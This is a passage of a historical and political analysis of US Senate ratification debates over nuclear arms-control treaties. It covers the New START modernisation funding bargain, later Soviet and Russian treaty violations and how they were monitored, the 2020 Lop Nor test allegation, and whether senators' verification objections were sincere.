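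The memo to Republican senators broke down the extra $4.1 billion:

- About $1.7 billion was for construction and maintenance at various sites.
- About $1.1 billion was for contractors' pensions.
- About $1 billion was for work on the warheads themselves.
- $340 million was for two new plants, one for plutonium at Los Alamos and one for uranium at Oak Ridge.

More than a quarter of the increase went to the pensions, which Kyl and Corker did not count as modernisation. They complained that the two plants would now be finished a year or two late, in 2023 and 2024, and that the administration would not commit to building a new land-based missile. They also wanted assurances from the members of Congress who controlled spending, because a president can only request money.

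Obama answered the third demand in December. Four senior members of the Appropriations Committee, the Democrats Daniel Inouye and Dianne Feinstein and the Republicans Thad Cochran and Lamar Alexander, had written to him that they would vote for both the treaty and the money. They asked him to include the full amount in his future budgets and to exempt it from any limit on non-defence spending. Obama agreed to treat it like defence spending and promised to pursue the programmes "for as long as I am President", according to the letters, which Alexander placed in the Congressional Record.

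Obama also wrote to the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, that the treaty would not limit missile defences and that he planned to deploy all four phases of a new system in Europe. His letter allowed for changes to the later phases if technology or the threat changed. In 2013 his administration cancelled the fourth phase.

### Conditions that bound the president to report

The Senate put parts of the bargain into its resolution of ratification, which the Congressional Record prints in full. The president had to certify that he intended to modernise or replace American bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, to speed up the design of the two plants, and to request full funding once the designs were complete. He also had to tell Russia that the United States would keep improving its missile defences.

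The resolution declared that the United States was committed to providing at least the funding in the ten-year plan, but only as the "sense of the Senate", an opinion with no legal force. It did require the president to report if Congress appropriated less than the plan called for. He then had 60 days to explain how he would make up the shortfall, how it would affect American nuclear forces, and whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest.

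The Senate could hardly have demanded more. A resolution on a treaty cannot appropriate money or bind a later Congress, so at best the Senate could make a shortfall embarrassing. Laird's promises in 1972 had the same weakness.

### Why Kyl still voted no

Kyl won more than half of the $10 billion he had mentioned, and he still voted against the treaty. In November Kyl said that the Senate should not take it up before the new Congress met, because of its other work and the "complex and unresolved issues" that remained. Money was only one of these. In a speech in January 2011, printed in the Congressional Record, he explained at length what still troubled him:

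- The treaty's preamble linked nuclear weapons to missile defence, and Russia was now claiming that the preamble was binding.
- Russia rejected the Senate's view that the treaty left the United States free to deploy long-range missiles with conventional warheads.
- Russia's law approving the treaty prohibited giving the United States telemetry from new types of missile, as the treaty's opponents had predicted.
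- The administration had refused to show the Senate the full record of the negotiations.

Only the complaint about telemetry concerned monitoring, and no budget for laboratories could have met any of the four.

The money the administration offered Kyl may still have helped win votes, because he negotiated on behalf of other Republicans and some of them accepted the terms he had won and then refused. Corker, who signed the November memo with him, voted yes. So did Alexander, who told the Senate his reasons were that the treaty left enough warheads "to blow any attacker to kingdom come" and that Obama had committed himself to the $85 billion plan. Alexander also cited the inspections, the assurances on missile defence, and the support of six former Republican secretaries of state.

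### How many votes the plan moved

Four of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START (Corker, Alexander, Cochran and Isakson) had publicly tied their support to modernisation. If they had voted no, the treaty would still have passed by 67 to 30, so the modernisation plan was decisive only if it also kept at least three other Republicans from voting no.

The promise may well have helped win the Senate's consent to New START. In 2012 Alexander said he doubted that the Senate would have approved the treaty without it, according to Heritage Action's *New START's "quid pro quo" Stops*. Robert Gates, who had helped work out the plan, thought it had played "a fairly significant role". Alexander was by then complaining about the budget, so he had a reason to stress the bargain, but Gates's judgment is harder to discount.

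The plan also helped indirectly. When Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, James Baker and two other former secretaries of state endorsed the treaty in the *Washington Post*, they listed the modernisation money among their reasons, and other Republicans could then cite their endorsement. The Council for a Livable World (2010), a group that lobbied for the treaty, gave more credit to the military's support, those former officials, and the patience of Kerry and Lugar. The money and the military's support overlap as explanations, because Gates and the generals had wanted the money.

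### The dispute over whether the money arrived

New START took effect in February 2011. *New START and Nuclear Modernization Funding* (Reif, 2013) reports that later that month House Republicans proposed a spending bill that would have set the NNSA's weapons budget $312 million below Obama's request, and that Congress restored only some of the money. For fiscal year 2012 Obama requested the $7.6 billion in the plan, and Congress appropriated $416 million less. In August 2011 Congress had passed the Budget Control Act, which limited federal spending for the next decade.

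Obama himself first asked for less than the plan in his budget for fiscal year 2013. He requested $7.6 billion, about $300 million short, and put off the plutonium plant for at least five years. Kyl told the Senate in February 2012 that the budget would be $4.3 billion short over five years (Congressional Record, 2012). That was slightly more than the administration had added in November 2010 to win Republican support. Kyl also complained of two-year delays in work on two types of warhead.

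The administration's defenders answered that the 2010 figures were projections, that everyone's budget was shrinking, and that House Republicans had made the first cuts. They also had a technical defence. As the Arms Control Association's *GOP Raps Obama on Nuclear Budget* points out, Obama had certified only that he intended to request full construction money once the designs were complete, and they were not.

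This defence was accurate, but Obama had promised in his December letter to pursue these programmes while he was president, and a five-year delay put construction of the plutonium plant beyond even a second term. The better argument was that the plant was no longer worth its price. The Pentagon wanted to be able to make 50 to 80 plutonium cores a year, and the NNSA could make 10 to 20, which its head said was enough for the next decade. A National Academy of Sciences panel found that an existing building at Los Alamos could make at least 40 after fairly cheap changes. The appropriations committees of both houses accepted the delay.

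Senators who felt cheated had few remedies. The president's report on the 2012 shortfall arrived almost four months late. It was a page and a half long, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and requested no extra money. House Republicans passed a bill that could have blocked the treaty's reductions, but the Senate Armed Services Committee did not do the same, and the White House threatened a veto.

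In June 2012 Corker made the one threat he had left, saying that he would hesitate to support another treaty of any kind from Obama until the funding changed (Collina, *Key Senator May Oppose New Treaties*). The White House was then hoping for Senate votes on the Law of the Sea convention and perhaps on the test ban. Neither came to a vote while Obama was president. There were many other reasons for that, but breaking a promise to a Republican who had voted yes cannot have improved their chances.

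Spending on the NNSA's weapons programmes fell below the 2010 plan in the early years but had begun to exceed it by 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations* (2020). Congress gave the programmes $15.9 billion for fiscal year 2022, while the plan had projected less than $10 billion for 2020, the last year it covered. Later presidents and Congresses made those spending decisions, so little of the increase can be credited to the 2010 bargain.

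### What the payments cost

How much the administration conceded for New START depends on the baseline. The November concession alone added about $6 billion over ten years. The whole plan added about $16 billion to the $70 billion that Kyl and Corker thought the old complex needed just to keep running. Compared with continuing the 2010 budget of $6.4 billion for ten years, it added about $22 billion, without allowing for inflation. Not all of this was a concession, since the administration's own review of nuclear policy had called for modernisation before Kyl began to bargain.

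Very little of the money went towards catching Russian cheating, though new plants could in principle help the United States respond to it in time. A country that can quickly make or restore warheads has less to fear from late detection. Kyl and Corker made a version of this argument when they objected that up to 1,500 reserve warheads might go without maintenance. Those warheads would have been useful if Russia had suddenly exceeded the limits. The new plants would have come too late to help, because they were due to be finished in 2023 and 2024 and the treaty's original ten-year term ended in February 2021.

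Concessions that addressed cheating cost much less than a new missile and were easier to reconcile with a treaty's purpose. Presidents could also deliver some of them at once. Kennedy could order his agencies to prepare for new atmospheric tests, and Reagan could put satellites in his budget. Glenn is the clearest case of a senator whose vote depended on such a concession, but he never got to vote on the treaty.

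## How compliance and monitoring turned out after the votes

Senators who demanded better monitoring, or more weapons in case monitoring failed, were preparing for violations. Moscow did break several of the agreements they had debated, as well as the 1972 ABM Treaty on missile defences. The table lists the main cases and an unproven accusation against China.

| Case | Activity began | Washington knew | Public charge | What followed |
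|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar (ABM Treaty) | By early 1982 | Mid-1983 | January 1984 | Moscow agreed in 1989 to dismantle it |
| SS-25 missile (SALT II) | 1983 | 1983 | January 1984 | Reagan dropped SALT II's limits in 1986, and the missile stayed |
| SS-23s in Eastern Europe (INF Treaty) | Before June 1988 | Early 1990 | February 1991 | Washington pressed the host countries to destroy them |
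| 9M729 cruise missile (INF Treaty) | By 2008 | 2011 | July 2014 | The United States left the treaty in August 2019 |
| Halt to inspections (New START) | August 2022, after a pandemic pause | At once | January 2023 | Washington withheld its own data |
| Alleged Chinese nuclear test | June 2020 | Not public | February 2026 | Private talks |

### The radar and the second new missile

The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help guide a missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood in central Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow said it was for tracking satellites. In September 1989, after more than five years of denials, Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar, and the next month Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, admitted that the radar had broken the treaty. Gorbachev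 wanted START, and Washington had refused to conclude it while the radar stood.

The SS-25 tested Gordon Humphrey's doubt that American analysts could measure a 5 percent change in a missile. SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM. Moscow used its allowance on the SS-24 and described the SS-25 as an improved version of the old SS-13. Although the Americans had lost their monitoring posts in Iran and the Soviets were encrypting much of their telemetry, the analysts concluded that the SS-25's payload had grown by more than 5 percent. Moscow replied that they had underestimated the payload of the SS-13. The monitors had detected the SS-25 on its first flights, but they could not settle the dispute over measurements, which was the kind Humphrey had expected.

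### The 1993 report on violations of the INF Treaty

In March 1993 the executive branch sent Congress the report on Soviet compliance that the Senate had demanded when it consented to START I. By Hafemeister's count, it had 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on acts of compliance and 1.3 comparing the two. For the INF Treaty, the report made the comparison in one sentence, concluding that the treaty's achievements had on balance strengthened Western security. The report's title also left out the words "military significance", which were in the title the Senate gave it.

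The report listed six breaches of the INF Treaty:

- The Soviets moved missiles on their launchers, which the treaty allowed only at repair and elimination sites. They had announced nearly 200 of these trips themselves.
- They made errors in their lists of missiles and sites, and corrected them in the summer of 1988.
- They moved training launchers without notice, because they did not think the treaty required it.
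- Two SS-12 missiles turned up at a base that should already have sent them away.
- Some SS-20s stood briefly outside the boundaries of two sites where the Soviets were destroying missiles.
- For ten days in March 1990, the Soviets refused to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory.

Hafemeister judged that none of these was militarily significant, and attributed most of them to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. That seems right for five of the six. The Soviet refusal to allow X-rays at Votkinsk could have been serious, because a banned SS-20 might have left the factory disguised as an SS-25. David Boren and William Cohen had raised this danger in May 1988. The Soviets objected to the American procedures, the Americans changed them, and the X-rays resumed. The inspectors knew on the first day that something was wrong, and they could cite written inspection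 rights.

### Seventy-two missiles that nobody had asked about

The INF Treaty required Moscow to destroy its SS-23s, and Moscow destroyed 239 of them under inspection. Another 72, or 23 percent of the 311 known missiles, were in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Washington learned of them only when the East German government announced that it was getting rid of its SS-23s.

Moscow said it had handed over the missiles before the treaty took effect, and the three countries were not parties to it. The treaty obliged each side to eliminate "its" missiles and never to produce or test more. American lawyers had to combine these rules to argue that the treaty banned transferring missiles after the signing. The clearest charge concerned the re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads back through the atmosphere. Moscow had probably failed to destroy them by the treaty's procedures.

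Hafemeister writes that American negotiators had never asked whether Moscow shared such missiles with its allies, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing I missiles that West Germany owned and controlled jointly with the United States. If they had asked, they might have learned of the SS-23s or been told an outright lie, which would have made the later charge easier to prove.

The SS-23s were the kind of deception Jesse Helms had in mind in 1988, when the Senate rejected his amendment on false or misleading information. But he had focused mostly on the SS-20s, and the 300 extra missiles he feared have never been found. The 72 SS-23s could carry 72 warheads, about 2 percent of the 3,154 that the destroyed Soviet missiles could have carried. The governments that held the SS-23s were also leaving Moscow's control.

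### The 9M729 and the end of the INF Treaty

Russia's next breach was much larger. American officials told reporters in 2014 that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by 2008, and that they had seen a compliance problem by the end of 2011. Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, later described how Russia had hidden the breach. The treaty let a country test a sea-launched or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to ranges well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each set of tests looked legal, so analysts had to work out that both used the same missile.

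Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, said that keeping inspectors at the Votkinsk factory gate would not have caught the 9M729. Smith thinks this misses the point, since gate inspectors count declared missiles and satellites are used to find secret ones. He is right about these roles, but they mean that the monitoring he wanted restored could not have prevented the worst Russian violation of the period.

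Smith also points out that Russia was preparing this violation while the Senate debated New START. He is sure the treaty would have failed if senators had known, and he may well be right, since it passed with six votes to spare. Christopher Bond had listed the treaties that Russia was violating, but the main one missing was the INF Treaty.

The Obama administration raised the missile privately with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. Until late 2017 the United States would not name the missile publicly, partly to protect its sources, and Russian officials claimed not to know which one it meant. Russia had deployed the missile by 2017. It maintained that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of building missile-defence launchers in Europe that could fire banned cruise missiles.

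The INF Treaty's commission could not resolve the dispute over Russia's missile, according to Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). They advise governments to take such complaints to a commission early and in confidence, because positions harden after public accusations. This is usually sensible, and it worked for several small breaches of the treaty. Washington also tried to settle the missile dispute privately for more than a year before going public, but Russia had already been testing the missile for about five years and evidently wanted to keep it.

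### New START without inspectors

For its first nine years, New START mostly worked as its supporters had promised. Both sides used their full inspection quotas, and by 2014 they had exchanged more than 3,000 notifications, according to Ifft. The United States certified Russian compliance. Even Smith conceded in 2020 that Russia appeared to have complied, though he added that "we've never found anything successfully hidden".

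The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia refused to restart them in August 2022. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while NATO sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges. The United States then withheld its own data and refused Russian inspections, which gave Russia little reason to reconsider.

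Bond's objection proved strongest here. He had warned that New START relied on inspections much more than START I had. Once the inspectors were gone, American analysts could still count launchers by satellite but had to estimate how many warheads they carried. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit of 1,550 warheads during parts of 2024, but that the department could not be sure. An excess that small would be far below William Perry's threshold for a militarily significant violation. As far as is publicly known, the breakout that Bond feared more did not happen.

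New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump called it a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The claim of gross violation was fair for the inspections and data exchanges, but much less so for the warhead limit. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, and China refused. The two governments reportedly discussed observing the limits informally for six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

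Each country now relies on its own satellites and other national technical means to monitor the other's strategic forces, as the United States did in 1979. Their treaty commitment not to interfere with those means has also lapsed. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi's statement did omit China's usual demand that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it joins talks.

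### The tremor near Lop Nor

The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. According to NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart*, he said China had muffled the explosion by decoupling, the technique Jon Kyl had warned about in 1999. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an "explosion" of magnitude 2.75 that resembled neither an earthquake nor mining. According to the National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*, China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and said Washington wanted an excuse to resume its own tests.

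The station belongs to the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the network could detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more and had detected all six North Korean tests (CTBTO (2026)). On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had recorded two events 12 seconds apart, both far below that level. Floyd said that this data alone could not establish their cause. The coordinates he gave put the events about 60 kilometres apart. One explosion could not have caused both if those locations were exact, but locations for signals this weak are rough.

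The formula from the dispute over Soviet test yields gives an idea of the size. If the two constants add up to 4.45, a common value for hard rock, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to

$$Y = 10^{(2.75-4.45)/0.75} \approx 0.005 \text{ kilotons},$$

or about 5 tonnes. With Kyl's maximum muffling factor of 70, the explosion could have been as large as about 380 tonnes, still below the CTBTO's threshold. Seismologists derived the formula from much larger explosions, so these figures are rough.

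Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, sets out three possibilities: a test took place below the network's detection threshold, the analysts in Vienna missed a test, or there was no test. The public evidence is not enough to tell which is correct. Yeaw said he was relying on additional data, which outsiders cannot check. His superiors also had a motive to believe that a test had taken place, since Trump had already threatened to resume American testing. The CIA had the same difficulty determining whether there had been a test at Novaya Zemlya in 1999.

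Both sides of the 1999 debate can claim support from this case. The network is about twice as sensitive as its designers intended, and it did record the events. But opponents had said it would leave small tests in doubt, and this one is still in doubt after six years. Supporters had said only the treaty would give Washington the right to request an inspection. The treaty is not in force, because nine of the 44 required countries have not ratified it or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn ratification, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). American ratification alone would not have brought it into force, since China has not ratified either. Inspectors arriving in 2026 would also have been years too late to find the short-lived radioactive gases that a test leaves behind.

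American officials have instead met Chinese officials quietly during conferences in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. They proposed placing seismic instruments and radiation sensors to check for tests, according to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) explains that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test.

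### Detection

Leaving China aside, American intelligence discovered three of the five violations in the table. Russia refused inspections openly, and the SS-23s went unnoticed until a former Soviet ally revealed them. The three that analysts caught all involved construction or flight tests that satellites and listening posts could observe, while the SS-23s were finished missiles that nobody needed to test or move. This fits what the intelligence agencies had repeatedly told senators, that stored missiles were the weak point in monitoring.

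Ifft gives other examples of governments learning about secret weapons work by luck. Inspectors uncovered most of Iraq's illegal nuclear work only after the Gulf War had opened its facilities to them, a dissident group exposed Iran's uranium enrichment, and the Soviet anthrax programme came to light because a leak killed people living nearby. A count of known violations omits any that remain undiscovered, so the success rate of American intelligence is at most three out of five.

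### Timeliness

The United States easily met Paul Nitze's standard of timely detection with the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviets never finished. It did not meet that standard with the Soviet SS-23 missiles, though they had little military importance.

The 9M729 is the hardest case. If analysts understood the problem by the end of 2011, they had about five years before Russia deployed the missile. That was enough time to prepare a matching American missile or better defences in Europe, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2019. The condition $T_d + T_r < T_a$ failed because the response took too long, even though detection was fast enough. It is less clear whether Russia gained much, because it could already hit most of the same targets with ship- and air-launched cruise missiles, which the treaty allowed.

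### Response

Hawks had said since the 1980s that Washington was worse at punishing violations than at finding them, and the record largely supports them. Of the violations in the table, only the Krasnoyarsk radar ended because of American pressure. Reagan's decision to drop the SALT II limits did not remove any SS-25s. The first Bush administration decided that START mattered more than a dispute over 72 old missiles. Leaving the INF Treaty freed the United States to build its own missiles, but Russia kept the 9M729. Withholding New START data did Moscow little harm, since Moscow had already stopped sending its own. Ifft, who helped negotiate such treaties and favours them, also calls the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect" of verification.

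The hawks' argument has limits, though. Some of the weak responses were defensible. Delaying START over the SS-23s would have put off the elimination of Soviet long-range missiles and launchers to punish a government that was collapsing anyway. The hawks' usual remedy, leaving the treaty, also ends whatever inspections remain. The radar dispute shows that patient pressure could work when Moscow wanted something Washington was able to withhold. By 2014, Washington had no arms agreement to offer that Russia wanted more than the 9M729.

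## Whether the verification objections were sincere

Hawks were often right that Moscow would cheat and that Washington would respond weakly, but that does not show that these worries decided their votes. Barry Goldwater thought SALT II was verifiable and meant to vote against it anyway. A senator could also have thought a treaty unverifiable but opposed it for some other reason. The useful test of an objection is therefore whether the senator would have voted for a treaty that closed the gap he complained about.

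### Two views of the objectors

One reason to think the objections were sincere is that the intelligence agencies shared many of them. In 1994 the Director of Central Intelligence told senators that he could not claim high confidence in catching chemical weapons violations, and in 1999 the CIA could not say what had happened at Novaya Zemlya. Many objectors also asked for specific measures. John Glenn, for example, wanted advance notice of Soviet missile tests. Later events confirmed some of their warnings, as when 72 undeclared SS-23 missiles were discovered in Eastern Europe. Congress and the press would have made it hard for the United States to cheat in secret for long, so a senator who insisted on a count of Soviet missiles could argue that he was only asking for equal treatment.

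Sceptics answer that verification was an ideal objection for a senator who disliked a treaty for other reasons. Nobody could fully answer it, because no inspection system can prove that a country the size of the Soviet Union has hidden nothing. Much of the evidence was secret, so few outsiders could contradict him. Raising verification also sounded better than admitting that he wanted no limits on American weapons or did not want the president to have a success.

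Senator Jon Kyl's opening speech against the test ban gives the sceptics some support, because he thought that arms control itself did not work, and more seismic stations would not have satisfied him. According to the Congressional Record, he attacked arms control in general before he discussed the flaws of this treaty. He recalled that the Catholic Church had tried to ban the crossbow in 1139 and that the United States had ratified a pact outlawing war in 1929. He also quoted the columnist George Will, who called the Clinton administration's faith in arms control "superstition".

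Four tests can help to tell the two views apart:

- whether objectors voted for a treaty after negotiators had repaired the gap
- whether they kept complaining after they had an answer
- whether they also resisted the inspections that would have closed the gap
- whether they accepted weaker verification from a president they trusted

### Repaired gaps and lasting complaints

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the clearest case of sincere objection, because no senator voted against it once Moscow allowed measurements at the test site. David Boren's and William Cohen's objections to the INF Treaty also look sincere, because both voted for it after getting the clarification they wanted about inspections at Votkinsk. Jake Garn, a critic of SALT II, also voted for the INF Treaty, although better monitoring was not its only attraction.

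Other senators changed their demands but not their votes. Jesse Helms kept raising new objections to the INF Treaty as the Senate tabled his earlier ones. His question about the number of SS-20s was fair, but he also voted against treaties that raised quite different monitoring problems, and it is hard to name a change that would have won him over.

Some demands were impossible to meet, so they can't show whether the senators who made them were sincere. In 1997, a senator may have wanted the high-confidence condition on chemical weapons because he believed in it or because he knew the convention would fail it, and he would have voted the same way in either case.

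Several objections raised in the New START hearings persisted after they had been answered. *Stopping New START?* (Penketh, July 2010) describes Republican questions at the hearings about missile defence, missile silos, missiles carried on trains, inspections, and the modernisation of the American arsenal. Penketh considered missile defence the most controversial of these.

New START barred the United States from converting missile silos to hold defensive interceptors. The general in charge of missile defence said he would not recommend such a conversion anyway, and Robert Gates said it made no financial sense. John McCain replied that the ban might not be a meaningful limitation but was still a limitation.

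Saxby Chambliss worried that the treaty left out missiles on trains. A Pentagon official said that neither country had deployed any and that new ones would count, and Richard Lugar added that Russia had destroyed its old ones with American help. On the same day, two former officials testified that they were still troubled that the treaty did not mention these missiles.

James Inhofe, who later proposed to triple the inspections, boycotted the Foreign Relations Committee's hearings and said he would stay away until it called a witness opposed to the treaty. His complaint was fair, since all the witnesses so far had supported the treaty. Still, a senator with open questions about inspections could have asked the officials who negotiated them, so his boycott suggests that he had already made up his mind.

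The test ban treaty offers little evidence about whether the verification objections were sincere. The National Academies later answered much of Kyl's argument about muffled explosions, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty since, so no senator has had to show whether the findings changed their vote. Many opponents also had an objection about the American arsenal, which they could still have cited if their verification concerns had been met.

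### Senators who did not want inspectors either

A senator who wants to catch cheaters should welcome intrusive inspections, including inspections of the United States by other countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention tested this, because Republicans asked for search warrants and other limits on foreign inspectors there.

If inspectors have little chance of finding a hidden nerve gas laboratory in Iran, a senator can sincerely refuse to let them into American factories, because the intrusion would bring little security in return. But a senator who reasons this way will never accept a ban on chemical weapons, however well the inspections are designed. His real objection is to the ban, and poor verification is one of his reasons for thinking such bans don't work.

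The 28 senators who voted in 1988 to exempt conventionally armed cruise missiles from the INF Treaty were also willing to accept weaker verification to keep an American weapon, so verification was one of several considerations for them.

Inhofe passes this test. In 2010 he was willing to have Russian inspectors visit American bases three times as often. However, in 2003 he had voted for a treaty that provided no inspections.

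### The Moscow Treaty

On 6 March 2003, the Senate voted 95 to 0 to approve the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which had no verification provisions of its own (Congressional Record, 2003). George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed the treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, on 24 May 2002. Each country promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty expired. The treaty set no schedule for reductions, did not require either side to destroy a warhead or a missile, and let either side withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason.

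Kyl called the treaty "a masterstroke". He praised it for leaving out the "tortured benchmarks, sublimits, arcane definitions and monitoring provisions" of earlier treaties, and doubted that "a 700-page behemoth" like START I was still relevant. In November 2009, with a Democrat in the White House, he warned that the United States would lose a significant source of information when START I expired. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, had already noticed the change in 2003. He recalled that some Republicans had opposed earlier treaties because of poor verification, and concluded that they now either cared less about verification or were "more willing to trust rather than verify".

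The Republicans had four defences. Several senators noted that START I's inspections would continue until December 2009. Lugar added that Americans working on the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid for dismantling Soviet weapons, watched Russia destroy four missiles a month at one plant. Orrin Hatch of Utah said that Russia now competed with the United States in the United Nations Security Council rather than in strategic arms. Kyl pointed out that the United States had decided how many warheads it needed before the negotiations, so the treaty only confirmed a cut that Bush had already wanted to make.

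The last of these is the strongest. If the United States would have made the cut without a treaty, then Russian cheating would not have deprived it of anything. The United States also kept the removed warheads in storage and could leave the treaty on three months' notice, so it could respond quickly to cheating. New START, by contrast, required some American cuts.

The argument about START I is weaker than it sounds. Jim Bunning, a Kentucky Republican, told the Senate that the START inspectors would be around for another decade, but their right to inspect ended on 5 December 2009. The Moscow Treaty's limit applied only on 31 December 2012, so START I could show what Russia was doing in the early years but not whether it met the limit. The Nunn-Lugar workers could confirm that Russia had destroyed missiles, but the treaty limited warheads.

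The claim that Russia was no longer an enemy had some merit in 2003. It had been almost as true in 1999, when Kyl warned that Russia still had over 6,000 strategic warheads, but the test ban also covered China, North Korea and other countries that nobody in the Senate trusted. By 2010 Russia had fought a war with Georgia, and American officials had complained about its conduct under START I. A hawk could honestly have trusted Moscow less in 2010 than in 2003. But that distrust would have been a reason to want inspectors back in Russia, and rejecting New START would have left the United States with none there.

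### Kerry's request for a report

The Senate's treatment of one amendment is better evidence of whether the objections were sincere than the final vote. John Kerry, who called the Moscow Treaty "as flimsy a treaty as the Senate has ever considered", proposed a condition that would have imposed no obligations on Russia and left the treaty's text unchanged. It would have required the Director of Central Intelligence to send the Senate a formal annual estimate of how well the United States could monitor Russian compliance. The estimate would have included a rating of low, medium or high for American confidence in counting the deployed warheads on each type of Russian weapon, and an assessment of what would happen after START I expired.

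Lugar opposed Kerry's amendment, saying that the treaty did not require Russia to let anyone see warheads being destroyed, so the report would cover matters outside the treaty. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, made much the same point and added that nothing in the treaty stopped Russia from building 10,000 more weapons before 2012. Kerry answered that his amendment concerned deployed warheads, which the treaty did limit, and its text supports his answer.

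The amendment lost 45 to 50. All 48 Republicans present voted against it, as did Biden and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat. One of those Republicans, Conrad Burns of Montana, had told the Senate that Russia could not yet have a blank cheque to carry out the treaty, and that American inspectors could not enter the sites where Russia kept 90 percent of its materials for weapons of mass destruction.

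Penketh reports that in 2010 Republicans pressed the Obama administration to hurry with a National Intelligence Estimate on Russia's compliance with START I. Christopher Bond then based his case against New START on the classified estimate of how well the United States could monitor that treaty. He, Kyl, McCain, Inhofe and Chambliss had voted in 2003 against asking for an estimate of this kind.

Senators had respectable reasons for voting against Kerry's amendment. The resolution already required a yearly report with a best estimate of Russian force levels and news of any effort to extend START I's inspections. Lugar and Biden had agreed to oppose further amendments because they wanted both countries to approve the treaty quickly, and Lugar hoped for Russian help over North Korea and Iraq. But that report left out the grades, which critics had quoted in every other debate since 1979.

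The Democrats' record has a similar weakness. In 1999 Herb Kohl argued that tests too small to detect were too small to matter. In 2003 Kerry and Dianne Feinstein complained that the Moscow Treaty had no verification provisions, and in 2010 both defended New START, which allowed fewer inspections than START I. A senator could consistently hold all these positions if he thought that 18 inspections a year were enough and none were too few. But every Democrat present voted for the Moscow Treaty, so their complaints about verification did not decide their votes either.

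### The votes across treaties

The table shows how nine senators voted on four treaties and on Kerry's amendment. A dash means the person was not a senator at the time.

| Senator | INF Treaty, 1988 | Test ban, 1999 | Kerry's amendment, 2003 | Moscow Treaty, 2003 | New START, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Lugar (R) | For | Against | Against | For | For |
| Jesse Helms (R) | Against | Against | – | – | – |
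| John McCain (R) | For | Against | Against | For | Against |
| Jon Kyl (R) | – | Against | Against | For | Against |
| James Inhofe (R) | – | Against | Against | For | Against |
| Christopher Bond (R) | For | Against | Against | For | Absent |
| Sam Nunn (D) | For | – | – | – | – |
| Joseph Biden (D) | Did not vote | For | Against | For | – |
| John Kerry (D) | For | For | For | For | For |

McCain, Kyl, Inhofe and Bond voted for every treaty in the table that a Republican president had signed and for none that a Democrat had signed. The strength of verification does not explain this, because they voted for the Moscow Treaty, which had the least, and against New START, which had inspections, a shared database and some exchange of test data.

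Two Republicans did not fit the pattern. Helms opposed a treaty that Reagan had signed, and Lugar supported one that Obama had signed. Inhofe had also opposed START II, which George H. W. Bush signed, so he was not simply following his party.

### The higher price that doves pay

There is a reason why an honest senator might want less verification from one president than from another. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, set it out in a mathematical model of arms control. Suppose that a country spends a share $m$ of its resources on its military and its adversary spends $m_F$. A politician's satisfaction is

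$$U = (1-m) + g\,\frac{m}{m+m_F}.$$

The first term is what remains for other purposes, and the second is the country's share of influence in the world. A hawk cares more about influence, so he has a higher $g$. The president knows whether the adversary will keep the treaty, but most senators do not.

In an invented example, both countries spend 25 percent, and a treaty would cut both to 16 percent. If the adversary complies, influence stays evenly divided and everyone gains 0.09 from the savings. If the adversary cheats and stays at 25 percent, the country's share of influence falls from 0.50 to 0.39, a loss of about $0.11g$ to a politician who puts weight $g$ on influence. A dovish president with $g = 0.64$ loses only 0.07, less than the 0.09 saved, so he is better off with the treaty even if the adversary breaks it. A president with $g = 1$ loses 0.11 and would regret signing.

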